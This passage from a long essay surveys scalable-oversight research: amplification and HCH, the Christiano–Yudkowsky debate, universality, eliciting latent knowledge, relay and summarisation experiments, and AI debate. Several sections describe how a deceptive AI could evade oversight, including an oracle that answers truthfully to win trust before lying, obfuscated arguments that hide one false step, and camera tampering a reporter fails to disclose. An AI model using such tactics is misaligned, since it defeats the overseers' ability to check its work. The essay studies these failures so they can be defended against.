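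The team is slow and expensive, so the developers train a new model, A₁, to directly produce the answers the team would have given, a step called distillation. H then works with copies of A₁, and this stronger team supplies the examples for training A₂, and so on.

OpenAI, where Christiano worked at the time, describes a cycle that begins with models learning to do small tasks. People then divide slightly larger tasks into pieces the models can handle, and use the solutions to train models to do the larger tasks without help. If this works, repeating the cycle produces a system that can do very large tasks, even though developers had no direct way to train it on them at the start.

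*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) points out that the Go program AlphaGo Zero learns in a similar way. Its network suggests promising moves without looking ahead. A search uses these suggestions to look many moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen. The network then learns to suggest that move without a search, which improves later searches.

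In Go, however, the rules decide who has won. Yudkowsky imagined a Go network that has no such score and can improve its moves only by thinking longer. One could train a second network to immediately produce the moves the first would choose after 100 rounds of thought, and then let it think for 200 more. But if longer thought stops helping the original network beyond some point, its successors won't improve beyond it either, and there will be no outside check on whether their moves are good. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expects that to be enough, because he thinks people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face.

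### One question in a tree of copies

If every distillation were perfect, the cycle would approach an ideal that Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person H has a machine that answers any question exactly as H would if H had the same machine. Asking the machine a question is then like asking a copy of H, who can question further copies. Nobody can build HCH, but people can ask how capable and trustworthy it would be. In 2016 Christiano called it the best precise definition he had of "a human's enlightened judgment".

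Suppose somebody asks H how much time a GPS satellite's clock gains in a day. H remembers that motion slows a clock and height speeds it up, and asks about each effect separately. The copy who gets the question about motion knows the formula v²/2c² but not the satellite's speed, and asks another copy for it. That copy divides the length of the orbit, about 167,000 kilometres, by the 12 hours it takes, and answers 3.9 kilometres a second. The copy with the formula can now report a loss of about 7 microseconds a day. The branch of the tree that handles height reports a gain of about 45 microseconds. H subtracts the loss from the gain and answers 38 microseconds, without ever seeing the satellite's speed. The copy who calculated that speed never learned that the question was about clocks.

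Each question has to be easier than the one it came from. If H passed the question on unchanged, every copy would do the same and nobody would do any work. If questions lead back to themselves, the definition doesn't determine a single answer. One reader imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, which would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that somebody would have to rule such cases out.

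The tree also depends on the person at the top knowing how to divide the question. Newton in 1687 might have asked how heat and weaker gravity affect a pendulum. His copies would have answered carefully, but those were the wrong questions, and the tree would have had to discover relativity before it could calculate the 38 microseconds.

A reader once asked Christiano about such a tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and can ask ten questions. That makes about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. Christiano guessed that the tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could pass on references to long documents without copying them out. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. Physicists needed much less than three million years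 to get from Newton to Einstein, but no one in the tree can work for more than a day.

### What every round has to preserve

For the cycle to continue, several things have to be true in each round:

- H must be able to break harder questions into easier ones, without reaching a point where more assistants stop helping.
- The team as a whole must not start working towards something that none of its members wants.
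- The new model must answer as the team would have, including on questions that were not in its training.
- The whole process must not cost so much more than ordinary training that developers skip it.

The list doesn't require H to learn anything. H may be the same person in round 50 as in round 1, with the same education and the same few hours for each question. In that case H is a fixed listener, and any understanding of A₅₀'s work belongs to the team, which is a collective listener. This is a weaker result than the induction from small steps is meant to establish, since under premise 2 people themselves can come to grasp each new stage. It might still be enough for safety if the team could reliably warn H about anything harmful.

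Distillation is a weak point, and a commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* called making it safe the hardest challenge in the plan. Yudkowsky pointed out that it is easy to test whether a program solves Rubik's cubes, but much harder to test whether it does anything else. A program that passes the first test could also be using the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. A perfect imitation of H would do this only if H would. But Yudkowsky thought perfect imitation was harder to achieve than superior skill, because a program would need more than the ability to beat a great Go player to pass for that player under a scholar's scrutiny.

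Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He proposed what he calls informed oversight, in which each new model's overseer is smarter than the model and can look inside it. Being smarter isn't enough, because an overseer who rewards a weaker system may still be unable to judge its work, as Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains. For instance, a brilliant editor who has never read the original can't tell that a story is stolen. Christiano also wanted ways to find the situations in which a model is most likely to behave badly. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or finding these situations was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his plan was doomed.

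### Workers who live for a day

Yudkowsky's best-known objection, from the same 2018 exchange, concerns the team rather than the model that imitates it. He imagined workers who each start out knowing arithmetic, are clever enough to understand algebra by the end of the day, and then stop existing. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks.

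Training a network means repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that reduces its errors. Knowing how the slope of the error changes makes better steps possible, but for a million weights this would take a table of a trillion second derivatives, called the Hessian. Hessian-free optimisation avoids building the table. It calculates the table's effect on one direction at a time, which takes little more computation than calculating the slope, and combines a series of these results to find a good step.

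Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation because it has no simple metaphor. A teacher can compare a second derivative to acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no comparison that would let someone without calculus use the method in a design, and he thought it very unlikely that such a person would invent one.

The workers could still carry out the method. People who know algebra can follow a rule such as "to differentiate xⁿ, multiply by n and lower the exponent by one" without knowing what a derivative is. With enough rules and people, they could run any computer program, including an AI system far more intelligent than they are. Yudkowsky compared such a worker to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

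He called such a team a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese characters. The answers make sense, but the person understands none of them, and Searle concluded that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese merely by running a program. Yudkowsky argued instead that the room as a whole may understand Chinese even though the person doesn't, and that if the room orders dinner, the person's taste in food has no influence on the order. In the same way, kind and honest workers can't make a system kind and honest if they don't understand what it is doing. If they don't understand Hessian-free optimisation, for example, they can't tell whether someone is using it for good or evil.

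Much of the difficulty comes from the one-day limit. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would have less of a problem. But the developers need many examples to train each model, and they couldn't collect enough if each one took a month. A day is little time to learn a new concept. Children need about a year to get from "one" to counting, and a worker who reads a page about derivatives in the morning would have learned little more than placeholders by evening. Distillation might partly make up for this, since a model can retain what it learns from round to round while the workers can't. But the workers would still have to judge a model that knows things they don't.

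### Christiano's replies

Christiano answered that he doesn't argue that a system is aligned because its parts are, any more than he would argue that a system made of aligned neurons is aligned. He thinks a system becomes misaligned because something in it is searching hard for a result that people don't want. His plan is to begin with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing one, and repeat.

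Christiano granted that well-meaning workers could set off a harmful search by accident, for example by trying thousands of plans and keeping those that their colleagues approve of most. Yudkowsky expected a powerful search of this kind to find ways of manipulating the colleagues. Christiano agreed that this would put them "back to square one". Amplification works only if people can make progress on hard problems without such searches, and he described the dispute as being about whether people can divide up cognitive work in this way.

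Paul Christiano believed that experiments should settle whether small steps are enough. Nobody could expect the AI of 2018 to invent a new training method, so he suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. He believed that dividing up work could achieve things that seemed to him even harder than Hessian-free optimisation. Researchers have since run experiments on both divided tasks and debate, and some encountered obfuscated arguments, which contain a false step that nobody could find with reasonable effort.

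Christiano's reply answers the Chinese Room comparison fairly well, because the comparison shows only that good parts are not enough. But the workers must still notice when a calculation turns into a harmful search, which is hard for people applying rules they don't understand. Christiano therefore needed a way to say how much the team must know about what it is running.

### Knowing everything the computation knows

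In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) asks whether some kinds of reasoning work well but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. He calls an overseer "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any computation somewhat smaller than itself. "Ascription" refers to the beliefs an outsider can reasonably attribute to a computation.

One can find out what the overseer believes by asking. The computation might be a chess program or an image classifier that never answers questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable method of attributing beliefs to it. For example, a program "knows" in this loose sense that 113,327 is prime if it returns 1 for that number and would have returned 0 had the number been composite.

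Let 𝔼 stand for our own expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for those we read into the computation. The overseer dominates the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

If an overseer dominates a computation, we should trust the overseer's estimate whatever else we learn about the beliefs of either. Suppose the overseer puts the chance that a bridge will hold at 70 per cent, and we then discover that the computation's behaviour implies 20 per cent. We should stay at 70, because the overseer has already taken into account whatever led to the lower figure.

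No single overseer can dominate every computation, since there is always a larger one, so Christiano lets the overseer's working time grow. If an HCH tree could carry out a computation mechanically with N days of work, universality requires that the tree dominate the computation when given k times N days, where k is the same constant for every N. If k is 3 and running the program takes a million days, three million days must be enough to know everything the program knows. Yudkowsky's bureaucracy can already run the program in the first million. Universality is therefore the claim that understanding a computation never takes more than a fixed multiple of the work needed to run it.

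If the claim is true, it is very useful. Suppose an AI system designs a computer with a hidden back door. If the system is right that the back door will work, an overseer that dominates the system will know about the back door too.

Christiano considers how hard it would be to dominate several kinds of computation. If a program has learned a few axioms and reasons from them in ordinary steps, the tree can follow the same steps and accept the axioms because they predict the data well. An atom-by-atom simulation of a room is harder. If two people, Alice and Bob, are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but none of it is in terms such as "Alice is annoyed". The tree has to search for a "bridging" hypothesis that connects the positions of atoms with facts about people.

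Christiano's hardest example is a program that predicts the stock market by solving a problem about a large table of numbers. Each row stands for some property of the world, but the rows are unlabelled. A mathematician might find an argument for why the method works, but Christiano doesn't think the tree can rely on finding one. It could be harder to find than the method itself, or much longer, and some good methods may have no clean argument behind them. The tree would have to guess what the rows mean and accept a guess if it explained the program's success more simply than any alternative. Christiano describes this part as very speculative.

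Christiano is more hopeful about systems that design their own successors, which are closer to the chains in this inquiry. If process f designs a new reasoner g and has good grounds for trusting it, an overseer that dominates f also knows those grounds and can start from them when overseeing g. He worries more about programs that were found by search and simply work. So in his view, a long chain of deliberate steps may be easier to oversee than a single step that nobody reasoned out.

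An overseer may also need to examine earlier steps in the chain. *nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a deceptive AI system and a lookup table of its answers to every possible question. The table behaves just as badly but does no reasoning, so an overseer who examines only its internals will find no deception. Real systems aren't lookup tables, but distillation could produce something similar if it copied a powerful system's answers without the reasoning behind them. The overseer would then have to inspect the training process as well as the model.

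### The Ramanujan question

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu asked whether universality could hold for a mind like that of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Zhu writes that Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, almost all of which mathematicians have since proved correct. Ramanujan credited them to his family goddess and described visions in which scrolls of mathematics unfolded before him.

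In one story about Ramanujan, a friend gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right, and the friend asked for n and x. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction and so on, which gives the solutions for streets of every length. When the friend asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem, and then it came to him which one.

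A tree of ordinary people can solve this problem. It could use 451 copies, one for each value of n. With some algebra, it could also find Ramanujan's general answer. The condition on the houses simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2. If p = 2n + 1 and q = 2x, this becomes p² − 2q² = 1, so p/q must be very close to √2. The continued fraction for √2 gives better and better approximations, which begin 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408. Every second one, starting with 3/2, satisfies the equation. From 577/408 we get n = 288 and x = 204, the only solution in the range.

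Each line of this is easy to explain to someone who knows algebra. Zhu accepts that breaking reasoning into explicit steps is enough to check Ramanujan's results. He doubts whether it can reproduce the intuition Ramanujan used to find them, and he knows of no mathematician since who has reasoned the same way. If an AI theorem-prover had intuitions like Ramanujan's, a universal tree of ordinary reasoners would have to match the prover.

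Christiano replied that a universal reasoner may use an intuition simply because it works. If an oracle has produced thousands of formulas and nearly all of them were true, the tree can reasonably expect the next one to be true. The tree needs more than this track record only if the oracle's intuitions also contain information that nobody can test against past results. The dangerous case is an oracle that gives correct answers to win trust that it will later abuse. Its record would look perfect, so the tree would have to know what was going on inside it.

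So the tree can use Ramanujan's formulas without having his gift, which answers part of Zhu's question. But this gives people a reason to trust the formulas, which falls far short of surveying them. It also makes the tree's safety depend on distinguishing an honest oracle from one that answers truthfully for a long time before lying.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, doubted that the tree could do this within its budget. Dai guessed that the tree would have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover to dominate it, which might mean untangling opaque algorithms and developing new theories to explain why they work. To understand an AI like Ramanujan, the tree might first need a good theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved. Dai saw no reason why the time needed should stay within k times N. If a program that runs for N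 days takes N² days to understand, then one that runs for a million days would take a trillion days to understand, and no constant k would be large enough for every program.

Ramanujan's case suggests that the multiple can be large. In 2011 and 2012, researchers were still finding that passing remarks in his writings contained deep results that nobody had suspected. But they had only his notes, while an overseer could inspect every step of a theorem-prover's work. Thompson's chess table is a better comparison, because experts could look up any position in it and still couldn't extract its main ideas.

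Dai also suggested that an overseer who understood everything a model did during training would in effect be programming it by hand, with many small nudges, and so could never keep up with ordinary machine learning. Christiano answered that the overseer needs to know only the facts the model knows. In linear regression, for instance, having a computer fit a line to data is much easier than working it out by hand, but the result probably contains no knowledge that the user lacks.

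A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* proposed a weaker rule, under which the overseer rejects any computation it can't understand within k times N. This rule would be safer, but developers would lose every useful idea that takes more than that to understand. If some of those ideas are very valuable, somebody else is likely to use them.

### When training outruns science

By 2021 Christiano himself thought that amplification would leave a serious problem unsolved even if it worked as well as its supporters hoped. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem with a story about a vault that protects a diamond. The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI.

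An AI system runs the vault's machinery. Part of it, the predictor, works out what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. The plan may be too complicated for anyone to follow. It might keep the thief out, or it might let the thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the video would be the same either way. The predictor must in some sense "know" about the picture to have predicted what the camera would show.

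The developers want to ask whether the diamond is still there. They can add a part called the reporter and train it to answer in simple cases, where people know what happened. One kind of reporter translates the predictor's knowledge into human terms. Another kind works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both answer perfectly in the simple cases, so training may produce either. When someone tampers with the camera too cleverly for people to notice, only the translator will report it.

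One remedy is to have AI assistants teach people more about the world until they can recognise the harder kinds of tampering. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that amplification or debate has produced honest assistants. These assistants speed up "doing science", which here means everything people do to improve their own understanding, from reading books to running experiments. If people's understanding kept up with the predictor's model of the world, they would recognise any tampering represented in that model.

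Christiano and colleagues object that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, makes many small changes that each reduce the network's errors, whereas people accept a new idea because they understand it. There is no reason to expect the two processes to acquire the same knowledge with the same amount of computing. For example, it may take much less computing to train a stronger version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, than to train a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. Biologists might come to rely on such programs while knowing only that their predictions are good.

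The objection leaves open whether people could eventually learn these ideas. Christiano and colleagues want a safe method that takes only slightly more resources than training the same system without safeguards, because otherwise somebody will build the unsafe one. They are therefore asking what people can learn within that limit, which is much the same question Dai raised about k times N.

They treat the objection as plausible but unproven. In a note, they allow that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Until then, they count the objection as a failure of the method, because they want methods that work even in the worst case. A method that fails this strict standard might still work on every system that people build.

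They then consider a proposal called imitative generalisation, in which developers search directly for the change in human beliefs that would lead to the best predictions, and people then adopt it. But the beliefs that predict best might not include any concept like "diamond" or "thief". Someone who adopted them could predict the video perfectly and still be unable to say whether the diamond was safe.

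Christiano and colleagues think the worst mismatches between human and AI thinking are unlikely to resemble revolutions in physics, with people thinking in Newton's terms and the AI in terms of vibrating strings. They think this would be one of the easier cases, because science is unusually good at tracking how a new physical theory reproduces the old one. They worry more about messy ways of thinking that don't line up with human concepts at any level. If they are right, the chain from Newton to Einstein is a poor guide to how well people will follow an AI's ideas.

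Christiano and colleagues answered the question "So are we just stuck now?" with "Not necessarily", because people can learn an idea without having to rediscover it. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the program and a computer to run it. Physicists might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules themselves, but by watching it run, they might be able to match its parts to familiar objects within a few years. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's games did something similar on a small scale. But Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on the right match being obvious when people saw it. They wanted a procedure for recognising it in any model, and they didn't have one.

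Their proposal requires less understanding than amplification did. Nobody has to understand how the vault stopped the thief, as long as the system answers plain questions about what happened to the diamond. Alice could run her company on those terms, but she would still need some assurance that Bob was translating what he knew rather than telling her what she would have concluded herself.

### After the 2021 report

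In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for ideas about how to train an honest reporter. The rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals* required each entry to deal with every counterexample ARC had already published. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including honourable mentions, but no entry solved the problem.

In November 2022 Christiano described a different approach, mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers would collect cases where the diamond really was safe and look for what inside the network normally causes it to predict a video of a diamond. If the network later predicted the same video for a different reason, they would treat the plan as suspect. This could reveal tampering even if nobody understood how the thief did it. It is hard to define "a different reason" precisely enough to flag the fake picture while ignoring harmless changes, such as a new lock.

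Others have looked for knowledge inside existing models. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that researchers usually try some version of asking a model what it thinks, which can be reasonable in some contexts. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever a question contained the name "Bob". They could often recover the right answer from the numbers inside the network even when the model gave the wrong one, and this usually worked on harder questions than those they had used to develop the method. But they could tell when the method had succeeded because they knew all the answers themselves, and nobody could check it that way on an idea that only the machine had.

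## Experiments with divided tasks, debate and chains of AI overseers

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much people could achieve if each of them worked on a problem for only a day. Around 2018, the nonprofit research group Ought tried a much tighter limit in a game called relay programming, in which each member of a team has ten minutes to work on a programming puzzle before passing it to the next. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists the game as one test of factored cognition, the idea that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into parts that each need little context.

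One puzzle proposed for the game starts from 41,063,625, which is 345 cubed. Rearranging its digits gives two other cubes. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes, including itself. The programmer who proposed it didn't know how to solve it, expected to make little progress in ten minutes, and put the chance of solving it in five hours at 75 per cent. But a short solution is to list the cubes, sort the digits of each one, and look for a sorted string that appears five times. The answer is 127,035,954,683, or 5,027 cubed. A player who thinks of sorting the digits can finish in one turn. Puzzles like this mostly test whether somebody has the right idea within ten minutes, so they are a poor guide to problems that need a long series of ideas.

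A later experiment used the same format for mathematics problems. In *solving math problems by relay*, one of its organisers writes that there isn't much to conclude about the larger scientific question, and lists the make-up of the teams and the software among the complications. The organiser did learn something about designing software for handovers, and points out that anyone who returns to a project after a week away is running a relay with themselves. However, people returning to their own work remember a good deal that a new player would have to read.

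Ought also tested whether people can judge an argument in pieces. Its researchers wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some false claims because the argument for a false claim often contained an implausible step. But *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that people's judgements of single steps varied widely and that the combined verdict was unreliable.

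EleutherAI found a related problem in machines when it gave OpenAI's GPT-3 arithmetic problems nested to different depths, such as brackets inside brackets. At the shallowest level, GPT-3 got 66 per cent right when it worked in steps and 15 per cent when it answered directly. At the second level the figures were 39 and 4 per cent, and at the third 17 and under 2. Working in steps helped at every level, but a single mistake was enough to spoil the answer, and deeper problems gave more chances to make one. GPT-3 is long out of date, but any system that sometimes gets a step wrong will have the same difficulty at some depth.

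### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI tried dividing up a more natural task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could take in only about 1,500 at a time, so a simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. If each round shortens the text to an eighth of its length, three rounds reduce 100,000 words to about 200.

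People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two. They checked each summary only against the text the model had received, which was a passage from the book at the lowest level and a set of summaries at higher levels. They could therefore supervise the summary of a novel they had never read. Wu and colleagues estimate that each example would have cost more than 50 times as much if people had needed to read the whole book first.

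For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15 per cent got a 5. Some human summaries scored no higher, but on average the model's were clearly worse, and many of them read like lists of events. Ratings for whole books were also lower than ratings for any of the separate tasks, because the final summary contained errors from every level below it.

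One of these errors comes from *Pride and Prejudice*. A man asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage with the request and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Anyone working from the summary would have had no reason to doubt this. Wu and colleagues also worry that summaries could miss early details in mystery novels that may matter only at the end, and love or resentment that builds up through signs too small to mention in any chapter summary. Whoever summarises the early chapters has to guess what later readers will need, as chip designers did when they left timing out of the description of a correct processor.

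The method also lets someone who doubts an isolated fact in the final summary trace it down through the levels to the original text, though this tracing can't reveal a theme that every passage summary left out.

The experiment was a partial test of iterated amplification. A fixed rule divided the books, so neither people nor the model had to decide how to break up the task, and Wu and colleagues did not train a model to do the whole job at once. Training on higher levels of the tree was also hard. A model trained on only the first dozen or so passages of each book, plus the summary that combined them, did about as well as one trained on every level.

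### One false step in a hundred

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. In each round they pick one disputed claim and break it down further, until they disagree about something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a company's software. The dispute might narrow to one function, then to a single call to a library, and then to which version of the library the company runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if the debaters had unlimited computing power, a judge with little time could use this method to get correct answers to problems far too large to check directly.

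In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics problems. At first, the dishonest debater could win by being evasive or by changing what their words meant partway through. The researchers found remedies for these tactics. They countered ambiguity, for instance, by letting a debater question a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who didn't know how the argument developed after that point. But they found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments.

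Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges, chosen so that the factor is equally likely to be in any of them. The argument then has 100 steps, each stating that one range contains no factor. If all 100 steps were true, the number would be prime. One is false, but to anyone who can't factor the number, each looks 99 per cent likely to be true.

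The honest debater has to point to the false step. Doing this repeatedly, for smaller and smaller ranges, would factor the number, and no published method lets an ordinary computer do that in a reasonable time. The honest debater can truthfully say only that one of the steps must be wrong, and the dishonest debater doesn't know which one either.

If a dishonest debater's 100-step argument contains one flawed step, a judge who checks one step at random will miss the flaw 99 times out of 100. The judge would have to check 50 steps for an even chance of finding it. If each step is also too hard to judge and the debater splits it into another 100, the judge has 10,000 claims to search.

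The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because an honest argument may also have 100 steps that all need to be true. A dishonest opponent can say that one of them is probably wrong without being able to say which. In both debates, the judge sees a long argument that one side trusts, while the other suspects an error somewhere. Random checks of the honest argument always succeed, but so do almost all checks of the dishonest one. The judge has to check most of the steps to tell the two apart reliably, so the debate saves hardly any work.

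Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime numbers example would cause real trouble, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find the flaw therefore means little. They were more concerned about physics, where the dishonest arguments had no comparable feature for the honest debater to point out. They describe how to build such an argument. The debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that they can support almost anything.

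Honest arguments about the same physics problems also grew long. One had about 30 claims and another had more than 20 before the debaters had written out even half of the argument. To reach the right verdict, a judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

One possible answer is to hold a second debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. An expert who has solved many similar problems and learned which approaches get messy may well suspect that it is. But it is hard to turn that suspicion into steps that a layperson can verify. Barnes and Christiano think experts are rightly 90 per cent confident about many more questions than they could write out such steps for in a reasonable time.

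They conclude that we may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a flaw, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few flaws. Amplification has the same problem, because a person can divide a question into parts and nobody may notice that the assistants can't answer some of them. This is a serious problem for the claim that small steps are enough, since a listener can understand all 100 steps and agree that each is probably true, yet have no good reason to believe the conclusion. Smaller steps can even help a deceiver by spreading the doubt so thinly that no step looks suspicious.

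### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change which debater has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question and divides the argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover then chooses one claim to examine further and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover earns points only if it is right about the direction, and earns more the further off the estimate was. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

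With the 100 ranges, the estimator can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It then gives each claim a 99 per cent chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. To do well, the prover would have to find a claim for which 99 per cent is badly wrong. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is will almost certainly pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only one percentage point. If the prover splits that claim into 100 more in the same way, the error shrinks to about a hundredth of a point. The prover therefore no longer gains much by hiding a flaw from everyone, including itself.

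The main theorem has two parts. First, for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average winnings low without using much more computing power than the prover. Second, an honest prover can beat any estimator if it knows the answers to all its own claims and its argument is stable.

Stability limits how fast doubts add up. Suppose each of the smaller claims has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. For example, if 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, reversing ten of those 40 removes the majority. If an adversary picks the ten at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being reversed, but the conclusion fails every time, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be true, a 1 per cent chance of error in each can make the conclusion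 fail every time, so ρ is 100.

An honest prover will struggle to defend an argument of the second kind. It may correctly identify all 100 steps as true, but a dishonest estimator can give each a probability of 99 per cent, and the prover gains almost nothing by correcting any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method will reject some true claims for this reason. The method can't distinguish these claims from obfuscated ones, so it would have to accept both or reject both. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. This seems sensible, though plenty of important arguments, such as the safety case for a new reactor, rely on both mathematical claims and uncertain evidence.

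The theorem is also more limited than the example of 100 ranges suggests. In the proof, the estimator's work grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. That factor is 64 for two claims, about a billion for ten, and a 91-digit number for 100, so the guarantee is useful only when the prover offers a few claims at a time. The proof also shows that a good estimator exists, but its method for building one uses the correct answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds such an estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to later work.

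The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the authors found and fixed it. The corrected version of July 2026 thanks the proof assistant Lean for not accepting another author's incomplete understanding of earlier proofs.

### A conversation as a proof

Debate needs two systems with opposite aims, but most people who use AI question a single model. Zhang and colleagues treat such a conversation as an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover until a false claim would very probably have been caught. The classical theory assumes the verifier never makes a mistake, but Zhang and colleagues allow the person to get a check wrong and the model to answer a fair question poorly.

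In their main example, a model has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists everything that must hold, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and checks items at random against the original records. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the organiser carries out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the organiser does so. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

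1 − c(1 − q).

The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1, divides it by this number after every pass, and rejects the schedule after any failure. The organiser accepts only when the score reaches 20, so the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 5 per cent, whatever the model outputs.

If the list has 100 items and one is false, q is 99 per cent. When the organiser carries out 90 per cent of checks correctly, the formula gives 99.1 per cent, and the score first reaches 20 on the 332nd pass, which Zhang and colleagues compare with a budget of 20 rounds. The calculation quantifies the difficulty Barnes and Christiano found, which is that a random check is weak evidence when there may be only one error among many correct steps.

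Other checks are much more powerful. You can check whether a table of numbers is the product of two others by multiplying everything by a random list of zeros and ones and comparing the results. A wrong answer passes this test at most half the time, wherever the mistake is. Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such tests would accept a wrong answer at most 3.3 per cent of the time and a right one at least 91 per cent of the time. Doing the full multiplication once, with the same total effort, gives 6.2 and 94 per cent. Only the five tests meet both of their targets, which are to accept a wrong answer at most 5 per cent of the time and a right one at least 90 per cent of the time. But these figures rest on assumptions about how tiring each task is, and if the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would meet both targets too.

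Each extra check gives a true claim another chance to be rejected by mistake, so longer reviews aren't always better. In one of the paper's examples, people carry out about 98 per cent of checks correctly, and a false claim has a 20 per cent chance of passing a correct check. A review then needs at least 2 checks to keep false acceptances below 10 per cent, and can have at most 11 if it must guarantee accepting 80 per cent of true claims.

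All this requires a known limit on how often a false claim can pass. The organiser knows that limit because the list of requirements is complete, but nobody has a complete list for a claim such as "this business plan is safe".

Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the method on people. They ran conversations between models, but without the prescribed checks or the evidence score, so the results don't test the theorems. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of them. It accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. On a harder set of questions, where Sonnet simply tried to answer, Haiku accepted 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25 per cent of its right ones, so Haiku's approval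 was no evidence that an answer was right.

Experiments with human overseers give reason to doubt that c is always high. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people online and gave them hard questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. The participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading the arguments helped when GPT-4 was wrong but brought no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results and found that people had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

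### Each overseer trusts the next

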